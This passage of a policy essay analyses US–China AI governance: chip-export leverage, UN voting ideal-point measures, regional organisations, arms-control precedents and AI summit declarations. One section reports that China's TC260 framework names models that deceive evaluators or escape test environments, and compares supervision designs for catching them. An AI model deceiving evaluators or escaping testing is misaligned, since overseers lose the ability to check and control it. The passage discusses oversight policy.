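Supply restrictions give leverage only if the other side believes that agreement would end them. In the earlier example, a reluctant party lost 3 by accepting a stricter rule. Suppose foreign chips are worth 6 to that party, and the others offer to supply them if it signs. Signing benefits it only if it thinks the chance of getting the chips is above one half. If it learns to make better chips at home, so that foreign ones are worth only 4, the chance must be above three quarters. Once they are worth 3 or less, the offer cannot succeed even if the party is certain it would get the chips.

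A restriction that lasts for years can lose leverage because it gives the other side a reason to develop substitutes. Frequent policy changes also reduce trust. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators cited security risks, and they also had a domestic chip industry to protect.

The opposite argument is that controls provide more time and make restraint easier to sustain. In Gan's model, a pause cannot start if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, so keeping China's stock of chips smaller might make a pause possible. But the model includes only how long each country has to respond to cheating. If the Chinese government saw the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, it could conclude that a pause would serve the same purpose and refuse to join one.

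The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how trade restrictions can encourage states to join a treaty. It required members to ban imports of the controlled gases from countries outside the treaty, except those that met its limits anyway. A country facing the ban could therefore end it by joining or by meeting the limits. American chip controls give China no comparable way to have them lifted, because they exist largely to preserve a technological lead, and no promise about safety would remove that motive.

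The United States could make a narrower offer while keeping its export controls. It might license more chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors and reported large training runs, and revoke the licences if access stopped. This would give China something in return for admitting evaluators, which it otherwise has little reason to do. China would also have to believe that neither Congress nor the next administration would undo the arrangement.

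## Differences in policy preference

Whether the next US administration would keep such an arrangement depends on its preferences, which we can't infer from its political regime or openness to trade. The bargaining models in earlier sections treated each party's ideal point as known to everyone, but nobody can observe a government's preferences directly. Gallop and Minhas's *A network approach to measuring state preferences* notes that scholars have generally inferred preferences from alliances or votes at the United Nations. Alliances reveal little about states that have few of them, whereas almost every state votes in the UN General Assembly every year.

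### What a vote reveals

The simplest approach is to count how often two states agree. The S-score, a common measure of agreement, gives a pair of states 1 for casting the same vote, 0.75 if only one of them abstains, and 0 if they take opposite sides, then averages these scores over all the votes they share. This average depends on what the Assembly happens to vote on, so a year of resolutions that nearly everyone supports makes every pair of states look aligned. The blogger yiqinfu's *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe* mentions the odd result that, by such measures, the United States and the Soviet Union appear to have voted more alike in parts of the Cold War than the United States and Russia did afterwards.

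Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, proposed a different method, which estimates an ideal point for each state over time, from 1946 to 2012, on a single line that reflects its position towards the US-led liberal order. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, sets out a version of the model. A state's inclination to support a resolution is Z = βθ + ε, where θ is the state's ideal point, β measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and ε is random variation. The state votes yes if Z is above an upper cutoff, votes no if Z is below a lower cutoff, and abstains in between.

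Suppose the cutoffs are 0 and −1, and higher ideal points are closer to the United States. One resolution has a β of −1, so it appeals to states far from the United States, and another has a β of 0.

| | Votes yes | Abstains | Votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = −1, state at −1 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| β = −1, state at 2 | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| β = 0, either state | 50% | 34% | 16% |

A vote on the divisive resolution is good evidence of where a state stands, while a vote on the other is none. Researchers see only the votes, so they use a computer to search for the ideal points, cutoffs and values of β that best explain all the votes.

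The S-score and the ideal-point model can give different answers. Chupilkin asked several language models to vote on 5,555 resolutions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 supported 97 per cent of them. On votes since 2001, the S-score ranks China as the permanent member of the Security Council closest to GPT-5, because China also supports most resolutions. The ideal-point model gives more weight to divisive resolutions and ranks Russia closest.

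Neither method shows why a state voted as it did. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. Chupilkin notes that the text also included contestable provisions on trade, finance and technology transfer, so the vote doesn't show that the United States objected to the right itself. And since most Assembly resolutions are not binding, a government can vote with its region or with friendly states and face few consequences. It might be much less willing to go along with them on an agreement that obliged it to act.

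### How repeated resolutions fix the scale

If two states agree on 90 per cent of votes one year and 60 per cent the next, either at least one of them has changed position or the Assembly has taken up more contentious subjects. Repeated resolutions help to separate these explanations. The Assembly votes on some texts repeatedly with little or no change, and the model keeps β and the cutoffs the same across these votes. If both states vote on the old texts as they did before, the model attributes the drop in agreement to the new agenda. If one of them switches from yes to no, the model changes its estimate of that state's position.

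Chupilkin matched 1,360 of the 5,555 resolutions to at least one other in this way. Voeten, who maintains the original estimates, calls identical resolutions "a kind of glue" in *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026).

The model assumes that the same words mean the same thing every year. If a government turned against an old text on nuclear testing because its neighbour had just tested a weapon, its overall position would appear to have moved, even if only its view of that neighbour had changed. The model also assumes that a state's position is probably close to where it was the year before, which steadies the estimates but makes sudden changes look smaller than they are.

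### Where the main parties stand

*Fragmentation?* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025) converts these estimates into a score for how far each country leans towards the United States or China. The score is the country's distance from China minus its distance from the United States, divided by the sum of the two distances, so the United States always scores 1 and China always scores −1. The table uses the data the Federal Reserve published with the note.

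| | All votes, 2021 | All votes, 2023 | Economic votes only, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| France | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Germany | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| India | −0.89 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| United Arab Emirates | −0.81 | −0.84 | −0.58 |
| China | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In 2023 Germany was about two-thirds of the way from China to the United States. India was about 15 per cent of the way if it lay between them, but the score can't confirm that it did, because a state further from the United States than China can also score above −1. In 2021 Iran scored −0.48 and Mexico −0.88, which makes sense only if Iran was such a state.

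The measured distance between two countries also depends heavily on the year and subject of the votes used. Airaudo and colleagues sorted countries into a US-leaning bloc, a China-leaning bloc and a nonaligned group. Using positions from 2023 instead of 2021 moved 48 per cent of countries to a different group, and using only economic votes moved 31 per cent. The choice of year also doubled an estimate of how far trade between the blocs had fallen relative to trade within them since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, from about 12 per cent to 24 per cent.

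### What a single line leaves out

A state can side with China on development and with the United States on defence, but a single score of its policy preferences averages the two. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) considers a second dimension, since earlier dynamic models had used only one. Another approach combines votes with other information. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) finds that the Gulf states vote much like China, but its method moves them closer to the American group for parts of the late 1990s, when their security ties with Washington were growing.

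UN votes can also be a poor guide to which countries will cooperate on AI. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar both had UN voting scores below −0.8 in 2023, and India's was −0.69, yet all three are partners in the US-led Pax Silica. A list of likely members based only on UN votes would have left them out.

### Votes and sponsors on AI

The General Assembly has voted on AI, mostly on its military uses. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) lists the results through 2024.

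| Resolution | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 (Belarus, India, Mali, Russia) | 11, including China, Israel and Saudi Arabia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 (Belarus, North Korea, Russia) | 15, including China, India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 | 2 (North Korea, Russia) | 5 (Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia) |

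General ideal points poorly explain the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. The 15 states that abstained had 2023 ideal points ranging from −1 for China to 0.86 for Israel, with seven above zero and eight below. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained, while Germany, whose ideal point is almost the same as theirs, did not. These five countries' fear of Russia is a likelier explanation, since a country that expects to fight a larger army may not want to rule out a weapon that needs fewer soldiers.

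They do somewhat better on military AI. All seven states that opposed that resolution or abstained had scores below −0.7. But dozens of other countries with scores that low, including China, raised no objection.

In 2024 the Assembly adopted the two resolutions closest to the subject of frontier AI without a vote, so sponsorship is a better guide to countries' preferences on them. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China proposed the other, on helping countries build AI capacity. Natorski reports that the American resolution's initial sponsors were mainly European and other developed countries, while China's were developing countries from Africa, Asia and the Middle East. This split looks much like the one on the general scale. The two sides then set up separate groups of supporters, with about 70 countries in the one led by the United States and Morocco and about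 80 in the one led by China and Zambia.

The United States has been increasingly isolated in votes since then. In November 2025 it voted in committee against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, though it had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

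Disagreement between great powers can also affect what other states do. In *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, Schneider and Urpelainen (2013) studied the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms that the European Union supported and the United States opposed. They argued that when powerful states disagree about a treaty, their influence over weaker states helps determine which of those states ratify it. The United States has not joined the protocol, which now has more than 170 parties and can work without it because importing countries can apply the rules at their own borders. A limit on training frontier models would be much less useful without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

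Smaller states have not had to choose between the American and Chinese texts, since supporting both has almost no downside for them. They might have to choose if one side offered chips only to countries that stayed out of the other's agreement.

### What four forums agree on

Official documents offer another way to infer preferences, and they cover subjects that never come to a vote. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analysed 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the initial coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

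All four forums prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. They differed more on how to act. To reduce bias in AI systems, APEC lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants training data that reflects African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions can achieve similar results. They conclude that countries can cooperate without identical rules.

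That is encouraging, but agreeing on a list of themes is easy. Almost any government can endorse education and international cooperation, and none of the ten themes mentions safety. The documents were also negotiated. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so a text from either forum shows what both could accept, which may be much less than either wanted.

The forums disagree most clearly about data. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent what it calls digital colonialism, while APEC promotes cross-border data flows to encourage trade. Turobov and colleagues regard both positions as rational responses to different economic circumstances, but they also describe data governance as a proxy for competing views of AI's purpose. If the second description is right, functional equivalence won't settle the dispute. A company can satisfy both forums by reducing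 bias in any of several ways, but it can't keep health records only in Kenya and also send them to a data centre in Singapore.

### Ends, risks and means

These cases suggest that "policy preference" covers several kinds of disagreement, which have different remedies.

- **Ends** are the outcomes a party wants. A government that wants AI to strengthen its control over public debate disagrees about ends with one that wants AI to leave debate free.
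- **Risks** are what a party thinks could go wrong, and how likely it is.
- **Means** are the instruments a party favours, such as a public inspectorate or private auditors.

Evidence can narrow a disagreement about risks. A disagreement about means may disappear if an accord specifies a result and lets each member choose how to achieve it. A disagreement about ends usually has to be settled by trading concessions or left out of the accord. A country's vote at the UN doesn't show which kind of disagreement is behind it. China and Poland both abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, and it seems unlikely that they had the same reasons.

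### The same dangers, different inspectors

The supervision of AI developers is a hard case in which Chinese officials and American executives now describe similar dangers. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee TC260, names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. In September, company leaders including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development.

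| | China's binding rules | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government regulators | An independent evaluator inside the company |
| When the rules apply | When a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China | While a developer is training a frontier model |
| What the checkers can see | Training data, labelling and algorithms | Whatever an employee could see, on a continuing basis |
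| What prompts action | Security assessments and filings, some of them before launch | A model showing specified dangerous capabilities |

The TC260 framework goes further than China's binding rules by recommending that developers validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. Amodei's plan is not American law either. The comparison is therefore between the views of a Chinese state committee and those of the head of one American company, and the US government may want neither approach.

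The two sides list many of the same dangers, but they may not consider those dangers equally likely, since a committee can list a danger that it thinks is remote.

The two instruments are not functionally equivalent for dangers that can arise before any customer uses a model, such as the model deceiving its evaluators or escaping from a test environment. China's binding duties fall on companies that serve the public, so they might not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use. Zhao adds that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service.

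An accord could try to avoid this problem by requiring the same tests at the same stage of training and letting each country decide who runs them. China could use a state regulator and the United States an independent evaluator. Washington would then have to trust a Chinese regulator's report on a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing would have to trust an evaluator working inside an American company. The choice of who runs the tests is partly technical, but it also determines how much assurance the other country gets.

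There is also a disagreement about ends. Amodei's essay combines slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry said that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a reply to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular mechanism. One way to test this would be to propose the evaluators to Beijing without the chip restrictions. If China still refused, its objection would probably be to outside inspection, whereas if it accepted, the obstacle would have been the attempt to keep it behind.

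Zhao thinks the most practical subjects for early cooperation are incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals and other non-state groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state groups as topics for the two governments to discuss. A duty to report incidents doesn't require them to agree on who should work inside a laboratory or who should lead in AI.

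### When the government changes

Preferences can also change much faster than political regimes. Voeten checks each year whether countries have changed their votes on repeated resolutions. In 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term, the United States changed its vote 12 times, more than in any previous year. It had switched 4 votes in 2018 and 3 in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed 5 of those in 2021. Argentina under President Javier Milei was the other country that stood out. By contrast, 104 countries switched no votes.

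The United States joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against a resolution that condemned the invasion of Ukraine. Hungary also voted against it, breaking the European Union's unanimity, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor*. On AI, the United States proposed the UN General Assembly's resolution on safe and trustworthy systems in 2024, then refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and in 2026 opposed the appointment of the Assembly's scientific panel. The usual division of states into democracies and autocracies counts the United States as a democracy throughout this period, so its regime type could not have predicted any of this.

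A change in one country's position can also make others appear to move. If China is at 0 on a line, the United States at 10 and Germany at 6.65, Germany's score is 0.33, as it was in 2023. If the United States then moves to 15 and nobody else moves, Germany's score falls to −0.11, and Germany appears to have moved towards China even though its votes have not changed. Voeten makes the same objection to press reports that the world is moving closer to Beijing.

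A new government may not want the accord that the old one signed. In the earlier bargaining example, a party with an ideal point of 5 is content with a rule of 5. If an election replaces its government with one whose ideal point is 1, the party is worse off with that rule than with no rule, and it has reason to leave. Ideal points estimated from past votes would not show the change until the new government had started voting. Statements about AI by the main parties and candidates before an election are probably a better guide.

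A government can also change its position while staying in office. India voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained in 2024, under the same prime minister.

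## Evidence from regional organisations

Governments that differ in regime, openness and policy preferences have tried for decades to cooperate through regional organisations. About 70 of these organisations existed by 2015, with similar official aims. According to *Explaining the Similarity of Regional Organizations*, which compared their founding agreements and later amendments, 97 per cent aim for economic development and 88 per cent for social development, while about 70 per cent cover security or the environment. If differences between members limit cooperation, organisations with more similar members should have made more progress towards these shared goals.

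Official aims can be a poor guide to what governments want. Chacha notes that many treaties in the developing world set ambitious goals and cite Europe as their model, but that some of the arrangements then stall or go backwards. Governments also copy institutions such as courts, which is easier than obeying them. The average pair of organisations shares about 15 per cent of its design features, but the East African Community's rules in 2009 shared 51 per cent with the European Union's in 1992, including a similar council, assembly and court.

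### Size or difference

Kelley argues that differences between members matter more than the number of members. On this view, membership rules affect how an organisation can influence states, that influence can make the states more alike, and more similar states can integrate further. A club can demand changes before states join, while a convoy has to influence them afterwards.

The EU's history supports the claim that size matters less than differences in interests and values, because its members kept integrating more closely as it grew from six countries. The Arab League had only seven founders in 1945 and achieved little. But no large region has reached Europe's level of integration by including all its countries from the start. African governments agreed in 1991 to create a single monetary zone by 2028, and some of them later formed separate groups to integrate faster than the slowest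 countries.

Larger groups are usually more varied, so the effects of group size and of differences between members are hard to separate in these cases. The same problem affects Chacha's finding that size held back integration in the developing world.

Neither explanation fits the Arab League well. It had only seven founding members, which shared a language, and five were monarchies. Kelley argues that Arab leaders created the League mainly to protect their sovereignty, so they agreed to keep it weak. Similarity helps only if the members want strong rules. In the earlier bargaining example, the parties at 1, 2 and 3 are likewise very alike but cannot agree on a strict rule.

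### Six organisations compared

The table combines Kelley's 2010 account of attitudes to sovereignty with more recent information. The OAS is the Organization of American States, and Mercosur is a South American trade bloc.

| | Political regimes | Attitude to sovereignty | Decision rule | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Democracies at entry | Members pool it in shared institutions | Weighted majority for most laws, unanimity for foreign policy and tax | Single market, and a shared currency for most members |
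| ASEAN | Mixed, from one-party states to elected governments | Non-interference | Consensus | Free trade area |
| African Union | Mixed, with more autocracies than democracies | Non-interference, except over grave crimes such as genocide | Consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority | Continental free trade area at an early stage |
| Arab League | Almost all autocracies | Strong defence of sovereignty | Under the 1945 pact, majority decisions bind only states that accept them | Free trade area, with many non-tariff barriers |
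| OAS | Mostly democracies | Strict non-interference at first, but now suspends some governments after coups | Majority vote, though members usually seek consensus | Election monitoring and human rights, but no trade agreement |
| Mercosur | Mostly democracies | No authority above the governments, but members must be democracies | Consensus | Customs union with many exceptions |

The EU fits the argument that differences between members limit agreement, since it has the most demanding entry rules and the deepest integration. The Arab League and ASEAN fit it less well. The Arab League's members have more similar regimes than ASEAN's, but they have not integrated further. When Kelley wrote, average annual income per person in ASEAN ranged from $209 in the poorest country to $50,000 in the richest, yet the members had a free trade area. The number of members doesn't explain integration any better,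 because the EU has the most, with 27 compared with 22 in the Arab League and 11 in ASEAN.

Mercosur's members also belong to the OAS, so their regimes can't explain why they have integrated further in Mercosur than in the OAS. Kelley thinks the OAS is too large and diverse for economic integration. Its purpose also differs from Mercosur's, because its founders wanted a forum for politics and security.

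Attitudes to sovereignty match the depth of cooperation best, but this is nearly circular. The main evidence that a government guards its sovereignty is its refusal to give authority to a shared institution, and an organisation whose members all refuse is bound to be shallow. Kelley also observes that African and Arab governments chose open membership because they wanted weak organisations. Their preferences determined the rules, so different rules might not have produced deeper cooperation.

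The OAS became more willing to intervene in its members' affairs, but mostly after those members had become democracies. Kelley finds little evidence that membership had made them alike. An accord on AI might face the same difficulty, since a better design would probably not make it strong if governments wanted it to be weak.

### Similar institutions and integration

*Regional Integration and Domestic Institutional Homogeneity* (Feng and Genna, 2003) compares the economic institutions of members of the EU, ASEAN, the Andean Pact and the Central American Common Market from 1975 to 1995. The comparison covers four areas: money and inflation, government operations and regulation, discriminatory taxes and the seizure of property, and international exchange. On this measure, a democracy and a dictatorship could be similar.

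They measured integration with a score that Genna (2007) sets out in full in *Power Preponderance, Institutional Homogeneity, and the Likelihood of Regional Integration*. The score gives each group 0 to 5 points in each of six categories (trade, movement of capital, movement of workers, the importance of shared institutions, monetary policy and fiscal policy) and averages them. A customs union gets 4 for trade. If it also allowed limited foreign investment and had shared institutions in name only, it would get 1 point for each, and with 0 in the other three categories it would average 1.

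Feng and Genna then used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one measure help predict another after allowing for the second measure's own past. In the EU, institutional similarity and integration reinforced each other. The less successful Latin American groups showed no such pattern. They conclude that forming an economic union requires the two processes to support each other. In *Domestic Institutional Convergence and Regional Integration* (2004), they suggest that this is because differences in areas such as property law and business regulation raise the cost of dealings between economies.

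That conclusion depends heavily on the EU, and 21 years is a short record for tests of this kind. The tests also can't rule out that some other change, such as a shift in economic fashion, made European countries both more alike and more integrated.

Genna later tested 432 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2000, this time comparing their democracy scores. More similar pairs were more integrated, but the estimated effect is tiny. Moving from identical scores to opposite ends of the scale lowers integration by 0.018 points out of 5, and the result passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. The evidence that integration makes countries more alike is firmer. When integration is one point higher, the two democracy scores are about half a point closer on a ten-point scale. (The results table dates the similarity a year before the integration that supposedly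 caused it, which is probably a labelling error, since the paper's equation has the opposite order.)

Genna calls these findings preliminary. The data were still missing many African and Asian projects, as well as economic figures for the Soviet bloc, so the sample probably lacks many of the neighbours that differed most during the Cold War.

Genna also found that trade was associated with more integration only when one country's economy was much larger than the other's. This seems discouraging for the United States and China, but it provides little evidence about two very large powers of similar size because the model measures inequality by the absolute gap in GDP. By that measure, economies of $20 trillion and $19 trillion are more unequal than economies of $2 billion and $1 billion.

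A later version of the study, by Genna (2011), covered regional organisations from 1970 to 2004 and again found that integration and institutional similarity affect each other. Mongelli and Dorrucci (2005) found a comparable loop in Europe, where institutional integration deepened economic integration, which then sustained institutional integration. If integration also makes members more alike, today's EU members are more similar than states need to be to start cooperating. Members of an AI accord might likewise become more alike after joining, although the Latin American groups show that this is not automatic.

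### When Europe is the model

Europe had unusual reasons to integrate. Kelley mentions the devastation of the Second World War, West Germany's willingness to limit its own freedom, and American aid that accustomed governments to outside conditions. *Comparative Regionalism beyond Europe versus the rest* (Lenz and Söderbaum, 2025) describes how researchers long treated the EU as a gold standard and judged other regions by how far they fell short. Other scholars thought the EU so unusual that they stopped comparing it with other regions.

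Lenz and Söderbaum think the field has largely moved beyond this division by comparing specific parts of organisations, such as individual policies and institutions. That approach is also more useful for AI, because integration scores capture little of what an AI accord would do. Suppose an accord sent inspectors into every frontier laboratory and did nothing else. It might score 2 points for shared institutions that gather information and give advice, and 0 in the other five categories, for an average of 0.33. It would score lower than an ordinary customs union, even though governments and developers would have to do much more than they do now.

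### Regional arms control

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe was closer to what an AI accord would need. In 1975 its 35 participants, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a non-binding agreement on security, economic cooperation and human rights. The conference decided by consensus, so any participant could block an agreement. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm to announce large military exercises in advance and to accept on-site inspections. No state could refuse an inspection, but none had to accept more than three a year. Governments with opposed regimes accepted intrusive checks, as they did in the INF Treaty the following year, but the Stockholm agreement was not a binding treaty.

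It still took eleven years, and the Soviet Union accepted the inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, which may explain more than the conference does. Kelley cites research by Thomas that credits the conference with influencing Gorbachev and other Soviet officials, but that research was about human rights.

Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from their region, though some were democracies and others were military dictatorships. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a state could follow the ban at once or wait until every eligible country had ratified, and most did not wait. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, accepted the ban in full only in 1994, after both had returned to civilian rule and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The treaty was useful before then, but for almost three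 decades it did not fully bind the two states most able to build a bomb. An AI accord without the United States and China would similarly fail to bind the states most able to build frontier systems.

### Clubs that demand change before entry

Among Kelley's remedies for differences between states, conditions for entry have the strongest record. Greece took well over a decade to adapt to the EU's single market rules, while the EU expected applicants from central and eastern Europe to adapt in less than ten years, before joining. Since 1994 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has successfully required applicants to abolish the death penalty. It has sometimes admitted states that promised other reforms later, and on at least some issues these states were less likely to carry out the reforms.

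Danne (2023), in *Regional Integration and the Rule of Law*, studied regional agreements and institutional reform in 144 emerging and developing economies. Agreements linked to the EU and NATO were an important reason why countries in eastern Europe and Central Asia reformed more successfully, while African agreements were a main factor in poor results. Danne tries to separate the effect of joining from countries' reasons for joining, which is difficult to do convincingly. The contrast fits Kelley's argument, because the EU and NATO could ask for a lot in exchange for membership.

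Members can also diverge after they join. The V-Dem Institute stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, sixteen years after the country entered the EU. Other members could no longer threaten to refuse it entry, so in 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary. The following year, Hungary passed judicial reforms to release other payments. An organisation that continues to supply something valuable therefore keeps some influence over existing members.

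Entry conditions would be hard to use on the leading AI powers. EU applicants wanted access to a much larger market and accepted rules that existing members had written. Neither the United States nor China is likely to apply to a club the other founded, and each has its own developers and a large home market. Entry conditions could still work for other countries, particularly those that wanted chips or testing tools from members.

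### Convoys that rely on influence afterwards

A convoy depends more on socialisation, changing what officials want or regard as normal through regular contact and persuasion. The evidence that this works is mixed. Kelley cites a study by Bearce and Bondanella which found that shared membership of international organisations made states vote more alike at the United Nations, especially in Asia, but votes can also become more alike because the agenda has changed. Kent documented more specific changes in how China defined its interests in areas from disarmament to labour rights, some of which became part of Chinese institutions.

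Myanmar is the main counterexample. ASEAN members hoped that admitting the country in 1997 would moderate its military government, but the government treated membership as a sign of legitimacy and increased its repression of the opposition. After the army seized power again in 2021, ASEAN leaders called for an immediate end to the violence, but the civil war continued.

Kelley thinks convoys have an advantage on security, because excluding a rival can make it more hostile. NATO's enlargement built trust with the countries that joined but increased hostility with Russia, which stayed outside. This is the best argument for starting an AI accord as a convoy that includes both Washington and Beijing. The drawback is that neither would have to change before joining, and whichever wanted weaker rules could keep the rules weak for both.

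The Council of Europe's experience suggests that members could partly protect themselves against others failing to follow through by exchanging benefits for completed steps instead of promises. For example, they could share testing tools only after a laboratory had admitted inspectors.

Punishing a leading power would still be difficult. In the 1990s, EU governments put about 96 per cent of European directives into national law, and only about one in ten suspected infringements reached the European Court of Justice. Kelley attributes this record partly to the threat of court action. Yet when France and Germany broke the euro's budget rules in 2003, the other members did not impose the agreed penalties.

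### Decisions without the accused state

The "consensus minus one" rule, which stops a state from vetoing action against itself, has a weak record. Kelley judges that Yugoslavia's eight-year suspension from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the conference's successor, achieved little. Kelley also reports the criticism that the suspension kept Yugoslavia out of the discussions meant to influence it.

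The rule fails if the accused state has a single ally, because every other member must agree. Belarus could have vetoed Russia's suspension after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The EU has a similar provision, which requires all the other members to agree that a state has seriously and persistently broken shared values. For years, the Polish and Hungarian governments promised to block its use against each other. In an AI accord with many members, the United States and China could probably each find at least one such ally.

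Even a successful vote to expel a leading AI power could backfire, because it would release that country from its duties. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later. Russians lost the right to take abuses committed after that date to the court that enforces the convention.

Consensus minus one would be more useful for small decisions that keep the accused state inside the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Any member can request an inspection of another, and the inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI accord could make it similarly hard to block an inspection or the release of its results. Nobody knows how well this would work against a major power, because no member had used the procedure by 2025.

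### Members moving at different speeds

Organisations can also ask different things of different members. Kelley describes three ways of doing this in the EU:

- In a multi-speed arrangement, everyone accepts the same goal but some members reach it later.
- Under variable geometry, a smaller group goes further and the others may never follow.
- In an à la carte arrangement, individual members opt out of particular policies, as Denmark did with the euro.

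Letting members adopt shared commitments at different times has a good record in European economic policy, where new members have used transition periods to adjust gradually. Temporary delays can become permanent, however. Sweden is legally committed to adopting the euro but has avoided it for decades by not meeting one of the conditions. ASEAN's 2007 charter also allows some members to go ahead before others, so this approach doesn't require as much integration as Europe has.

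A multi-speed AI accord could give countries without a frontier developer several years to set up reporting and evaluation systems, since the delay would do little harm. China and the United States would need to start any limit on training together, because a delay for one would require the other to slow down first, which would defeat the limit's purpose. Opt-outs would suit rules on political speech. The two governments are unlikely to agree on such rules, and they could exchange warnings about dangerous models without having them in common.

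Kelley also discusses dividing subjects between separate organisations. Western European governments kept human rights in the Council of Europe and economic integration in what became the EU, and discussed security with the Soviet bloc in a convoy. For AI, the United States and China could belong to a narrow organisation for incident reports and tests of dangerous capabilities, while groups of like-minded countries made their own agreements on trade and data. These groups could still damage the shared organisation if the excluded power saw them as hostile, as Russia did with NATO. China might well see the US-led Pax Silica as hostile.

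## What states have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023, governments have sought agreement on AI through both open and selective groups. The record is short and the same few countries belong to many of the groups, but it allows a first check of whether states with differing interests and values agree on less.

| | Members | US and China | Regimes | Binding | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
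| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Mixed | No | Recognise the risks of frontier AI and study them together |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Mixed | No | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The EU and more than a dozen states | US only, as a signatory | Mostly democracies | Yes, for states that ratify | Protect human rights and democracy where AI might harm them |
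| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | US only | Mostly democracies | No | Share research and test models together |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | China only | Mixed | No | Support inclusive and sustainable AI |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | Both | Mixed | No | Discuss AI and hear from independent experts |
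| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Both | Mixed | No | Support voluntary work on access, skills and trust |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | 29 countries | China only | Mixed | Founding agreement | Cooperate on AI development and governance |

None of these agreements obliges a developer to change how it trains a frontier model. Groups that include both democracies and non-democracies have produced only declarations and forums, while the one treaty on the use of AI comes from a mostly democratic group. That fits the claim that differences among states make agreements shallower. But the institutes' network is also mostly democratic, and its members have promised each other little more than joint research. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, which is separate from the 2025 summit statement, includes neither the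 United States nor China and is still fairly shallow.

### Who refused to sign

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later it attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. China's political regime can't explain the change, since it was the same at both summits, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian, signed both texts.

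At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

National indicators are also a poor guide to which states signed. The United States and Britain refused and the Netherlands and Singapore agreed, yet all four have the top score on the Chinn-Ito index of financial openness. UN votes are a slightly better guide, because Britain's position in 2023 was closer to the American one than France's or Germany's was, but they would not have shown how different the British and American objections were.

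A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. It had about three times as many supporters as the Bletchley text, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and paid less attention to catastrophic risk. States may have accepted a less ambitious text to gain more supporters, or the change may reflect the host's priorities, since each host chose a different theme and India wanted to emphasise development.

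### Binding rules among democracies

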